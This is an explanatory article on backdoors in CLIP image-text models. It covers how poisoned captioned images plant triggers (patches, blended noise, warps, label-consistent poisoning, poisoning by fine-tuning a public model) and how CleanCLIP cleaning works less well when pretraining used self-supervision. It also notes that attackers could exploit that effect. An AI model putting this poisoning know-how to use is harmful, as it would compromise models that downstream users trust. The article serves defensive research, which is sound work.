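# How a CLIP model's pretraining objective affects whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor

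## What is a backdoor in a CLIP model, and how is its removal measured?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a type of AI model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text go together. It learns from very large numbers of captioned images from the web, which nobody checks one by one. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by getting a few altered images into the collection. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular visual pattern, called the trigger, appears in a picture. The model behaves normally on other pictures.

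Developers can try to remove a backdoor by training the model a little further on data they trust. How well this works seems to depend on the model's pretraining objective, which is the quantity that the first round of training minimised.

### How CLIP matches images with text

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Both encoders share one space, so a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" can point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match, from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. If every arrow has length 1, the cosine is the inner product, found by multiplying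 the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried two designs for the image encoder, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. A ViT cuts the picture into squares and computes how each square relates to the rest.

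CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so to sort pictures, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and runs the captions through the text encoder. Each picture is assigned to the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples for the task. Radford and colleagues' best model got 76.2% of pictures right this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Writing "A photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging 80 different wordings added another 3.5.

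The attacker has to make CLIP give any picture with the trigger an embedding close to that of the word "banana", because CLIP has no fixed list of classes and therefore no "banana" output to tamper with.

### The two losses

Training adjusts the encoders to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The standard CLIP loss is the image-text contrastive loss (MMCL, for "multimodal contrastive loss", in much of the literature). It works on a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. These allow $N^2$ pairings, of which $N$ are right and $N^2-N$ are wrong:

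$$L_{\text{image-text}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle x_j, y_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle x_j, y_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle x_k, y_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle x_j, y_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the embedding of image $j$ and $y_j$ is the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The indices $j$ and $k$ run over the batch. The inner product $\langle x, y\rangle$ equals the cosine similarity because the embeddings have length 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the encoders.

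Each fraction in the first sum is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $j$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for the right image for each caption. The loss falls when the embeddings of an image and its own caption move closer together, and when those of mismatched images and captions move apart.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the caption probabilities. If an image in a batch of two has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, the right caption gets a probability of 55% with $\tau = 1$. With $\tau = 0.07$, the value Radford and colleagues started from, it gets about 95%.

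The unimodal self-supervised loss (often just SSL) never compares an image with a text. It needs an altered copy of every item, for instance a cropped or recoloured version of a picture, or a caption with a few words changed:

$$L_{\text{unimodal}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle x_j, \tilde{x}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle x_j, \tilde{x}_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle y_j, \tilde{y}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle y_j, \tilde{y}_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

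$\tilde{x}_j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ are the embeddings of the altered image and the altered caption. The first sum pulls each image towards its own altered copy and pushes it away from the altered copies of other images. The second sum does the same for captions. Captions have no influence on the first sum, so this loss might be expected to weaken a backdoor that ties a visual pattern to a word.

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) note in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* that several successors of CLIP add self-supervision during pretraining to get higher zero-shot accuracy. Their experiments compare contrastive-only models, which are pretrained with the image-text contrastive loss alone, with combined-loss models, which are pretrained with the sum of that loss and a self-supervised loss.

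### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Backdoors predate CLIP. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that an attacker who trains a network for a customer can deliver one that performs very well on the customer's own test images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) extended this attack to CLIP-type models with a much weaker attacker, who can only add a small number of image-caption pairs to the training data and has no control over how the model is used afterwards.

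In the basic attack, some training images carry the trigger, and their captions name the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Those images have little in common except the trigger, so ordinary training reduces the loss by moving the embedding of any image with the trigger towards the embedding of the target caption. Carlini and Terzis observed this effect in one of their backdoored models, where the embeddings of two random images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and those of two random images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78.

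An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a tiny fraction of the training pairs. Carlini and Terzis altered 300 pairs out of 3 million (0.01%) and reached a success rate of about 50% in zero-shot classification. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, later reached 95% with only 75 altered pairs. The two groups trained their models and placed the trigger differently, so the difference between their results is little help in predicting results elsewhere. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, still describe contrastive models as vulnerable to such attacks, through either the pretraining data or tampered model updates.

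Most of the experiments on cleaning use one of two datasets. Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) holds about 3.3 million web images, each with a tidied-up version of its alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. CC6M is a set of 6 million pairs that Verma and colleagues took from Conceptual 12M, a larger and noisier collection that Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) built by loosening the CC3M filters. Verma and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of each dataset (1,500 pairs in CC3M and 3,000 in CC6M), with "banana" as the target label.

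Triggers come in several kinds. In the BadNet attack, named after the 2017 paper, the trigger is an easy-to-spot patch, here a 16-by-16-pixel square of random noise placed somewhere on the image. A blended trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Bansal and colleagues made theirs by mixing four parts picture with one part noise. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly, always with the same smooth distortion. In the paper's test, people trying to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time with warped images and 7% with patches.

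All of these attacks leave a clue in the caption. A picture of a truck with the caption "a photo of a banana" looks wrong however well the attacker has hidden the trigger. A label-consistent attack removes that clue by adding the trigger only to images whose captions already mention bananas, so the captions stay true. The resulting backdoor is somewhat weaker. In Bansal and colleagues' models, it worked on about 84% of triggered test images, while each of the other three attacks worked on more than 99%.

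An attacker can poison the data before pretraining, but can also add a backdoor to a finished model. Bansal and colleagues took the public CLIP model, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs, and fine-tuned it (trained it briefly further) on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor then worked on 94.6% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. An attacker could upload such a model for others to download.

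The two ways of poisoning a model provide different evidence about pretraining. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data learns the backdoor along with everything else, under the same losses. Poisoning by fine-tuning adds the backdoor to a model that OpenAI had already pretrained with the image-text contrastive loss. If Verma and colleagues' results for such a model are labeled "combined-loss", the label refers only to the poisoning stage.

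### Measuring the backdoor and its removal

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its zero-shot accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Zero-shot accuracy is the share of clean ImageNet images that the model classifies correctly by the caption method. ASR is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label. Verma and colleagues put the trigger on every image in ImageNet's validation set and count how many the model classifies as bananas, whereas Bansal and colleagues exclude images of real bananas. This difference changes ASR by at most a tenth of a percentage point, because bananas are only one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

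Good cleaning lowers ASR without changing accuracy. Verma and colleagues count a model as clean once its ASR is 5% or less. This working convention is fairly lenient, since a model guessing at random among 1,000 classes would label only 0.1% of images "banana".

What the cleaning costs is the relative accuracy loss, the fall in zero-shot accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy before cleaning:

$$\text{relative accuracy loss} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

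Suppose a model classifies 12,000 of the 50,000 validation images correctly, a zero-shot accuracy of 24%, and labels 49,500 of the 50,000 triggered copies as bananas, an ASR of 99%. After cleaning, it classifies 9,000 clean images correctly and labels 2,000 triggered copies as bananas. Its ASR is now 4%, so the cleaning has succeeded by the 5% standard. Its accuracy has fallen six percentage points to 18%, a relative accuracy loss of 6/24, or 25%. For a model that started at 60%, the same six-point fall would be a relative loss of only 10%. Starting accuracies in this literature do differ that much. Verma and colleagues' models reach about 16–17% when trained from scratch on CC3M and about 24% on CC6M, and the ones they made by poisoning the public CLIP model are near 60%.

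Researchers can compute ASR because they planted the trigger themselves. A defender who has downloaded a model, or trained one on scraped data, can't compute it because they don't know whether there is a trigger, what it looks like or which label it leads to. They can't detect a backdoor from accuracy on clean images either, since Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant drop in any of the models they attacked.

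Nguyen and Tran describe a defence, Neural Cleanse, that tries to reconstruct the trigger from an ordinary classifier. For each label, it searches for a patch that would push images into that class, and it flags the model if one label needs an unusually small patch. This relies on the trigger being a patch, and Nguyen and Tran trained models with warped triggers that evaded it. The method also needs a list of labels to search, whereas CLIP accepts any caption. Bansal and colleagues give this open vocabulary as a reason why defences designed for ordinary classifiers are hard to adapt.

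Published results on cleaning are therefore something of a best case. Verma and colleagues try many learning rates, measure accuracy and ASR after every pass through the cleaning data, and report the most accurate version of the model whose ASR is at most 5%. A defender could produce the same versions and measure their accuracy, but would have to choose one without knowing which still had a working backdoor.

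Zero-shot accuracy and ASR may not show how hard a backdoor will be to remove. Verma and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 models from scratch on poisoned CC6M data. The contrastive-only model has a zero-shot accuracy of 23.76% and an ASR of 99.98%, and the combined-loss model has 23.86% and 99.45%. Training with both losses reached higher accuracy, so the researchers chose a checkpoint of the combined-loss model that matched the other model's accuracy. They then applied CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes a model on trusted pairs with both losses, to each model. This comparison tests whether the same cleaning can work on one model and fail on another that is just as accurate and just as thoroughly backdoored.

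## Why does CleanCLIP work on models pretrained only to match images with captions?

Bansal and colleagues presented CleanCLIP at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2023, and knew of no earlier defence for CLIP-type models. They tested it only on models pretrained with the contrastive objective alone, where it removes most of a backdoor with a small loss of accuracy. It needs no information about the trigger, the target label or the number of poisoned pairs. It also needs no class labels, unlike the supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder that they tried as an alternative.

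### The procedure

CleanCLIP starts with a poisoned, pretrained model and a set of image-caption pairs that the defender trusts. Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, about 3% as many as the model was pretrained on.

For each batch of 64 image-caption pairs, CleanCLIP makes an altered copy of every image and caption. It alters the images with AutoAugment, a ready-made collection of strong distortions such as rotations and colour changes. It alters the captions with EDA ("easy data augmentation"), which makes small edits to the wording. In an example from a workshop talk by Bansal and colleagues, "A dog wearing sunglasses" becomes "A dog wearing shades".

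The two encoders compute embeddings for the originals and the copies, and the procedure then takes a weighted sum of the image-text contrastive loss and the unimodal self-supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{image-text}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{unimodal}}$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each loss counts, and both are 1 by default. Only the self-supervised loss uses the altered copies. Each update slightly changes the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside both encoders) to lower the weighted sum of the two losses, and training moves on to the next batch.

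CleanCLIP makes ten passes through the trusted pairs, or about 15,600 updates. That is about 1% of the roughly 1.5 million updates in pretraining, which made 64 passes through 3 million pairs in batches of 128. CleanCLIP's updates are also smaller, because the learning rate, which sets their size, starts at 0.00001 in cleaning and peaked at 0.0005 in pretraining.

### Why it takes both losses

To find out what each loss contributes, Bansal and colleagues cleaned the same poisoned models in three ways: with the contrastive loss alone, with the self-supervised loss alone, and with both. Before cleaning, their BadNet model, trained from scratch on CC3M, had a zero-shot accuracy of 19.06% and an ASR of 99.94%.

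Ten passes through trusted data with the contrastive loss alone barely affected the backdoor, leaving the ASR at 99.8% and the accuracy at 18.49%. The self-supervised loss alone lowered the ASR to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 13.05%, a relative loss of 32%. With both losses, the ASR was 10.46% and the accuracy 18.10%, a relative loss of 5%.

It would be easy to conclude from this that self-supervision is the cure. On ASR alone it does beat CleanCLIP, but it gives up about a third of the model's accuracy to do so. The method that works is the joint loss. The other three attacks show the same pattern:

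| Attack | Before cleaning | Contrastive loss alone | Self-supervised loss alone | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 18.33 / 99.45 | 17.83 / 99.0 | 11.09 / 0.5 | 18.14 / 9.8 |
| Warped (WaNet) | 18.83 / 99.17 | 17.87 / 98.0 | 12.79 / 0.02 | 18.69 / 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 19.33 / 83.58 | 18.43 / 70.12 | 13.43 / 0.9 | 18.99 / 11.08 |

*Zero-shot accuracy / ASR, in per cent, from Bansal and colleagues.*

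The warped backdoor almost disappears. The other backdoors still work on about one triggered image in ten, so CleanCLIP at its default settings cleaned one model out of four by the 5% standard that Verma and colleagues later adopted.

Tuning the cleaning process closes that gap. Verma and colleagues ran the cleaning for 20 passes at a dozen or so learning rates. For their contrastive-only BadNet models, they found versions with an ASR of at most 5% and no drop in accuracy, which went from 16.00% to 16.49% on CC3M and from 23.76% to 24.04% on CC6M. They also repeated the comparison of the losses, and found that using either loss alone lowered the ASR only with a large drop in accuracy.

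A twentyfold increase in the number of poisoned pretraining pairs made the backdoor somewhat harder to remove, but CleanCLIP still removed most of it. Bansal and colleagues trained models on CC3M with 75, 300 and 1,500 BadNet pairs, then cleaned them with the self-supervised loss weighted eight times as heavily as the contrastive loss. The ASR after cleaning was 2.38%, 3.66% and 7.7%, respectively.

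All of these models are small, with accuracies below 25%. The public CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, is a more realistic target. Bansal and colleagues took the copy they had poisoned by fine-tuning and cleaned it with 250,000 trusted pairs, at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.4% to 57%. The ASR fell from 94.6% to 17%, so the trigger still worked on about one image in six.

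Removing the rest of the backdoor lowers accuracy. When Verma and colleagues poisoned the public model with the contrastive loss and then cleaned it until the ASR was at most 5%, its accuracy fell by 17% in relative terms. The evidence for using CleanCLIP on contrastive-only models is therefore strongest for small ResNet-50 models trained from scratch, where thorough cleaning did not reduce accuracy. With the public model, which is better, the defender has to choose between a leftover backdoor and a noticeable loss of accuracy.

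### The authors' explanation

The self-supervised loss makes each encoder organise its own modality (pictures or text) without reference to the other, and Bansal and colleagues reason that this should weaken the link from trigger to word. It would also weaken the useful links between pictures and words, so CleanCLIP uses the contrastive loss to preserve them.

This fits the comparison of losses well. With self-supervision alone, nothing keeps the two encoders aligned. The CleanCLIP paper says that such a model forgets the alignment it learned in pretraining, along with the false association. Some of the fall to 0.9% therefore probably comes from general forgetting. With the contrastive loss alone, the model retains what it learned in pretraining, including the backdoor.

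The embeddings provide a second kind of evidence. Bansal and colleagues took 500 ImageNet images, added the blended trigger to a copy of each, and measured how far the trigger moved the embedding. Their distance is

$$d = 2 - 2\cos(x, x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean image and its triggered copy. It is 0 when the two arrows point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

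In the poisoned model, the average distance between the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy was 1.62, a cosine similarity of about 0.2, and the triggered images formed their own cluster. CleanCLIP reduced the distance to 0.57, compared with 0.4 in a model trained without the trigger. This is about 86% of the way back to normal. The normal distance is above zero because the trigger adds noise over the whole picture, which changes the embedding even in a clean model. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone reduced the distance only to 1.58, according to workshop slides by Bansal and colleagues.

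The distance between triggered images and ordinary photos of bananas is harder to explain. In the poisoned model it was 1.5, and the banana photos sat among the other clean images. The backdoor could still work at that distance because a triggered image only has to be closer to the caption "a photo of a banana" than to the other 999 captions, and it can do that without being close to banana photos. After cleaning, Bansal and colleagues measured the distance at 0.5, less than the 0.57 between triggered images and their own originals. Without the same figure for a never-poisoned model, it is hard to tell whether this is a trace of the backdoor or just how that model arranges its images. The distances are good evidence that the separate cluster of triggered images broke up, but weaker evidence about where those images went.

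A further test shows that the cleaning changes the image encoder. Bansal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings of clean, labelled ImageNet images, without using the text encoder. A linear classifier picks a class from weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. The classifier labelled 89.81% of triggered images as bananas when it used the poisoned BadNet encoder, but only 3.73% when it used the cleaned one. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 40%. If CleanCLIP had only moved the text embedding of "banana" away from the embeddings of triggered images, the classifier would still have inherited the backdoor.

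### How can the backdoor fade if the trusted data contain no triggers?

The explanation so far is incomplete because none of the trusted images contains the trigger. The loss therefore never measures how the model responds to a triggered image, and no update is aimed at changing that response. Training the encoder to treat trucks and altered trucks alike does not obviously change how it treats trucks with a square of noise in the corner.

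CleanCLIP works on these models partly because the cleaning data contains no triggers. Poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the link from the trigger to "banana" during pretraining, but nothing reinforces it during cleaning. Verma and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding 5 triggered pairs to the 100,000 trusted ones. Contrastive-only models that kept their accuracy then also kept an ASR of roughly 30–50%. Much of the backdoor therefore survived even though the poisoning rate was a tenth of that in pretraining and the model saw triggered pairs only 100 times in total over 20 passes.

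The absence of triggers from the fine-tuning data can't fully explain why CleanCLIP works, however. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on the same trigger-free pairs with the contrastive loss alone, the ASR was still 99.8%. Something else must remove the model's response to the trigger, and there are two main candidates.

One possible explanation is that CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss trains the image encoder to ignore the distortions in altered copies of images. If the trigger looks enough like one of these distortions, the encoder learns to ignore it too, even though the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it. If this is right, CleanCLIP's success depends heavily on which distortions are used, and it should do badly against triggers that resemble none of them.

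Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, tested this on the public CLIP model. They replaced the usual noise triggers with regular patterns, such as thin coloured stripes or the word "Watermarked" printed across the image. CleanCLIP reduced the ASR to 19.5% for blended noise, but only to 61.8% for faint stripes over the whole image and 42.4% for the text, with accuracy about the same in all three cases. When they added stripes to the list of alterations and cleaned again, the ASR for the stripe trigger fell to 0.1% without reducing accuracy.

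This is the most direct evidence on the puzzle, since only the alterations changed between the two runs. A backdoor can fade almost completely when the altered copies contain something like the trigger and the captions stay accurate. Adding stripes to the alterations did little against other patterns, though, and the ASR for the text trigger fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Singh and colleagues think the standard alterations work well against noise triggers because those alterations include something similar to random noise. That seems plausible, but the stripe experiment doesn't establish it.

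The results for different amounts of trusted data seem at first to support the same idea. With only 10,000 trusted pairs, Bansal and colleagues reduced the blended backdoor to 5.9% and the warped one to 0.16%, while the two attacks that use a small patch, BadNet and label-consistent, stayed at 53% and 27.5%. AutoAugment mostly changes the whole picture, as blending and warping do, so an encoder might learn to ignore whole-picture triggers sooner than a patch.

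But this ranking depends on which dataset the trusted pairs come from. With 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a set of photos with captions written by people, BadNet was again the hardest to remove (29.3%, against 0% for blended noise). With pairs from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned web photos, BadNet fell to 2.5% and blended noise stayed at 19.7%. Accuracy dropped with both datasets, from an average of about 19% to 15%. The authors attribute the drop to the mismatch with CC3M, but they had also raised the learning rate fiftyfold, which could also lower accuracy.

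The other possible explanation is that fine-tuning moves the parameters away from the particular arrangement the backdoor depends on. If they move far enough in almost any direction, and nothing in the data restores that arrangement, the backdoor may break. The model's ordinary skills would suffer too, but training on the trusted pairs keeps restoring them.

Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP cleans only by destroying the original model, and that the self-supervised loss contributes nothing. They used a patch of coloured stripes as the trigger and varied the learning rate. As the rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00002 and then 0.00003, the ASR after cleaning fell from 89.1% to 62.3% and then 16.8%, while accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.0% and then 49.8%. They also kept the usual settings and raised the weight of the self-supervised loss, up to 1,000 times that of the contrastive loss. The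 ASR should have fallen if that loss were removing the backdoor, but it stayed about the same, even at weights high enough to hurt accuracy.

That conclusion looks right for stripes but goes too far as a general claim, because the same kind of experiment came out the other way with noise. Bansal and colleagues varied the self-supervised weight from 0.5 to 8 on their blended-noise model and held the learning rate fixed. The ASR fell steadily as the weight rose, while accuracy barely changed. They saw a similar benefit in a model trained on an unusually large number of poisoned examples, 1,500 BadNet pairs among 500,000. Raising the weight from 1 to 8 cut that model's ASR after cleaning from about 25% to 14%, again without hurting accuracy.

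The heavier weight probably did not do this by moving the parameters further. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients (the values that determine which way each parameter moves), so a heavier weight on one loss changes the direction of the updates much more than their size.

The two candidate explanations are compatible, and the comparison of losses by Verma and colleagues suggests how they fit together. In their contrastive-only models with noise patches, either loss alone lowered the ASR only with a large drop in accuracy, while the joint loss lowered it without reducing accuracy. If moving the parameters were all that mattered, any loss that moved them far enough should have cleaned equally well. So a large enough change to the model can break a backdoor, but it breaks other things too. The self-supervised loss allows removal with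 less damage when its alterations teach the encoder to ignore something like the trigger, and the contrastive loss protects accuracy in the meantime. Singh and colleagues' results with stripes show that when the alterations don't do this, a defender can still raise the learning rate, but the model loses accuracy.

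## What happens when pretraining already included self-supervised losses?

CleanCLIP needs a self-supervised loss to remove a backdoor, but using such a loss during pretraining doesn't keep backdoors out. Bansal and colleagues pretrained some models on poisoned CC3M data with both the contrastive and self-supervised losses. The triggers still worked on 90.72% of test images for the BadNet patch, 99.16% for blended noise and 88.42% for warping. With the contrastive loss alone, all three figures were above 99%.

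Bansal and colleagues' cleaning experiments used only models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, so nobody knew whether CleanCLIP could clean models pretrained with a self-supervised loss as well, such as CLIP's successor SLIP. Verma and colleagues tested this in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper. CleanCLIP did badly on their models pretrained with both losses, even after a long search for good settings. Their longer 2025 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adds a vision transformer, a poisoned copy of the public CLIP model and a second kind of attack.

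### How the comparison works

For the main experiment, Verma and colleagues trained four ResNet-50 models from scratch, a contrastive-only and a combined-loss model on each of two datasets. Training made 64 passes through data in which 0.05% of the pairs had the BadNet patch and a banana caption. For example, a picture of a Chinook helicopter at a war museum got the caption "a drawing of a banana".

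The banana captions and the zero-shot test both used the 80 standard wordings that CLIP users average to describe a class. This overlap probably helped the backdoors a little. All four models had an ASR above 99% before cleaning, but an attacker who knew less about the test might achieve a slightly lower one.

For each dataset, Verma and colleagues took the most accurate checkpoint of the contrastive-only model and chose a combined-loss checkpoint with similar accuracy. The two were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on CC6M and about one point apart on CC3M. The models still differed in batch size, which was smaller for the combined-loss models.

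Verma and colleagues cleaned the models with 100,000 trusted pairs, using 20 passes and batches of 128, which gave as many updates as Bansal and colleagues made. The main change was that they tried many learning rates instead of one default. They tried 13 on each CC3M model, from 0.00001 to 0.004. On CC6M, they tried 12 on the contrastive-only model and 23 on the combined-loss model, whose highest rate was 100 times higher than the contrastive-only model's.

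The model after each pass counts as a separate version, so the CC6M search produced 240 versions of the contrastive-only model and 460 of the combined-loss model. The reported result is the best among the versions that meet the 5% standard, so extra versions can improve it but can't make it worse. The uneven search therefore gave the combined-loss model a better chance of a good result.

### The cost in accuracy

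| Dataset | Pretraining | ASR before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Contrastive-only | 99.88 | 16.00 | 16.49 | +3% |
| CC3M | Combined-loss | 99.03 | 17.04 | 14.16 | −17% |
| CC6M | Contrastive-only | 99.98 | 23.76 | 24.04 | +1% |
| CC6M | Combined-loss | 99.45 | 23.86 | 13.05 | −45% |

*ASR and zero-shot accuracy in per cent, from Verma and colleagues. "Accuracy after" is that of the most accurate version with an ASR of 5% or less.*

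The contrastive-only models lost their backdoors and became very slightly more accurate. The combined-loss models lost theirs too, but much of their accuracy went with it. For CC3M the relative loss is

$$100 \times \frac{17.04 - 14.16}{17.04} \approx 17\%$$

which the paper rounds to about 20%. For CC6M it is

$$100 \times \frac{23.86 - 13.05}{23.86} \approx 45\%$$

The combined-loss CC6M model correctly classified about 11,900 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before cleaning and about 6,500 after. The contrastive-only CC6M model started within 50 images of that first number and ended at about 12,000. After cleaning, the combined-loss CC6M model was less accurate than the contrastive-only CC3M model, which was trained on half as many pairs.

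Verma and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP is ineffective on combined-loss models. This is fair if a defence has to keep the model useful, but the backdoor can largely be removed. In both datasets, cleaning lowered the combined-loss model's ASR to 5% or less, though no version with an ASR that low kept the original accuracy. The contrastive-only models did have versions that achieved both. Cleaning the combined-loss models with only one of the two losses was no better.

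The direction of this result is better established than its size. The loss on CC6M is much larger than on CC3M, but two datasets are too few to show that the problem grows with the amount of data, and CC6M also comes from a noisier collection. The 45% was measured after 20 passes over 100,000 pairs, and longer cleaning lowers it.

### Other models and another attack

The test on the public CLIP model deserves more weight than its place in the paper suggests, because that model is a more realistic target. Verma and colleagues poisoned one copy of it by fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone and another by fine-tuning with both the contrastive and self-supervised losses. The first copy had an accuracy of 60.30% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.20%, and the second had 59.81% and 90.24%.

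When fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 5%, the first copy lost 17% of its accuracy and the second lost 33%, which would leave them at roughly 50% and 40% accuracy. The search covered more than 60 learning rates for each copy, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

OpenAI had pretrained both copies with the contrastive loss alone. They differed only in how they were poisoned, and the poisoning used a learning rate 2,000 times lower than the training from scratch. Using self-supervision only while the model learns the backdoor therefore seems to be enough to make the backdoor hard to remove.

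This is a risk for anyone who downloads a model, because the attacker who poisoned it also chose the pretraining loss and could have added self-supervision just to help the backdoor survive cleaning. Adding self-supervision did weaken the backdoor, as the trigger worked on about nine in ten images, compared with almost all images in the model trained without it. But the weaker backdoor was harder to remove, so the ASR before cleaning is a poor guide to how hard the cleaning will be.

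With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the contrastive-only model lost 30% of its accuracy during cleaning and the combined-loss model lost 41%. The combined-loss model again lost more, but the contrastive-only result is more surprising because contrastive-only ResNet-50 models lost no accuracy during cleaning. So pretraining with the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee that a model can be cleaned without a large loss of accuracy, and the type of encoder also seems to matter a good deal.

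In the last comparison, Verma and colleagues poisoned 3,000 CC6M pairs with the label-consistent attack, which leaves the captions true. The two models had almost the same accuracy (about 23%) and ASR (88%) before cleaning. Cleaning raised the accuracy of the contrastive-only model by 10% in relative terms and lowered that of the combined-loss model by 16%. Accuracy can rise because cleaning also trains the model further on decent captions.

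The 16% loss is far smaller than the 45% loss for the ordinary patch attack on the same dataset. The label-consistent backdoor may be easier to remove because it was weaker to begin with, though the results for the public model are evidence against such a simple rule. The search was also finer this time, with 71 learning rates for the combined-loss model instead of 23, and a finer search can find a better version of the model, so the 16% and 45% figures are not strictly comparable. Comparing the two models within the label-consistent test is safer, because both had a fine search (44 rates for the contrastive-only model).

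The combined-loss model did worse in all five comparisons. The gap ranges from 11 percentage points of relative loss for the vision transformer to about 46 for the ResNet-50 on CC6M. A defender could therefore reasonably expect a larger loss from cleaning when the poisoned pretraining included self-supervision, but couldn't predict how much larger.

### Knowing when to stop

In practice, a defender has to choose a version of the model without measuring its ASR. How much this matters depends on how accuracy and ASR change during cleaning. Verma and colleagues tracked both from one pass to the next.

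Cleaning the contrastive-only CC6M model lowered the ASR and kept accuracy high in each of three runs with different learning rates. The model had nearly converged by the end of each run, so more passes would have changed little. Across all the learning rates tried on this model, higher rates lowered the ASR further without hurting accuracy.

A defender can therefore, without knowing the trigger, clean the model for as long as resources allow and keep the last version. For a model of this kind, that version is likely to be both accurate and nearly free of the backdoor.

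The combined-loss CC6M model's accuracy and ASR often didn't stabilize during cleaning. In all three runs the paper shows, the most accurate version with an ASR of 5% or less appeared partway through cleaning. Further cleaning could then lower accuracy and raise the ASR. A higher learning rate reduced the ASR but could reduce accuracy too, much as Singh and colleagues saw when they tried to clean striped triggers out of the public CLIP model.

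Suppose that cleaning a combined-loss model gives three versions (the numbers are invented). The first has an accuracy of 22% and an ASR of 80%, the second 13% and 4%, and the third 12% and 20%. The second is the best one to keep. But the defender sees only the accuracies, so the first version looks best by far, even though it has the most dangerous backdoor. Keeping the last version would also be a mistake, though a smaller one.

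Accuracy is then a misleading guide, because the versions that keep the most accuracy tend to be those that cleaning has changed least. The 13.05% figure for the combined-loss CC6M model is the result for someone who already knows which of 460 versions to choose. A defender without that knowledge would probably end up with a less accurate model, a working backdoor, or both. For contrastive-only ResNet-50 models, a defender could probably come close to the published result.

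A defender could not reliably solve this problem by planting their own trigger in the model and cleaning until it stops working. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the same cleaning nearly removed one trigger and left another largely intact, so the disappearance of a known trigger is weak evidence that an unknown one is gone.

The rise in ASR late in cleaning is odd because the trusted pairs contain no triggers, so the model can't be relearning the link between the trigger and "banana" from them. Most likely, some of the backdoor was still in the parameters when the ASR was low, and later updates happened to bring it back. If so, an ASR of 5% at one moment is weaker evidence of removal for a combined-loss model than for a model whose ASR falls and stays down.

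### When the trusted data contain a few poisoned pairs

CleanCLIP assumes that the trusted pairs are completely clean, which is hard to guarantee for 100,000 images and captions. Verma and colleagues tested the method with 5 or 10 poisoned pairs in that set. A defender who drew 100,000 pairs at random from the pretraining data would get about 50 poisoned ones, so even a check that caught 90% of them would leave about five.

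Five poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to make cleaning fail for every model tested. The contrastive-only models that kept their accuracy still had an ASR of about 30–50%, which fails the 5% standard but is a large improvement on 99%. A defender with no better data might find that reduction worthwhile.

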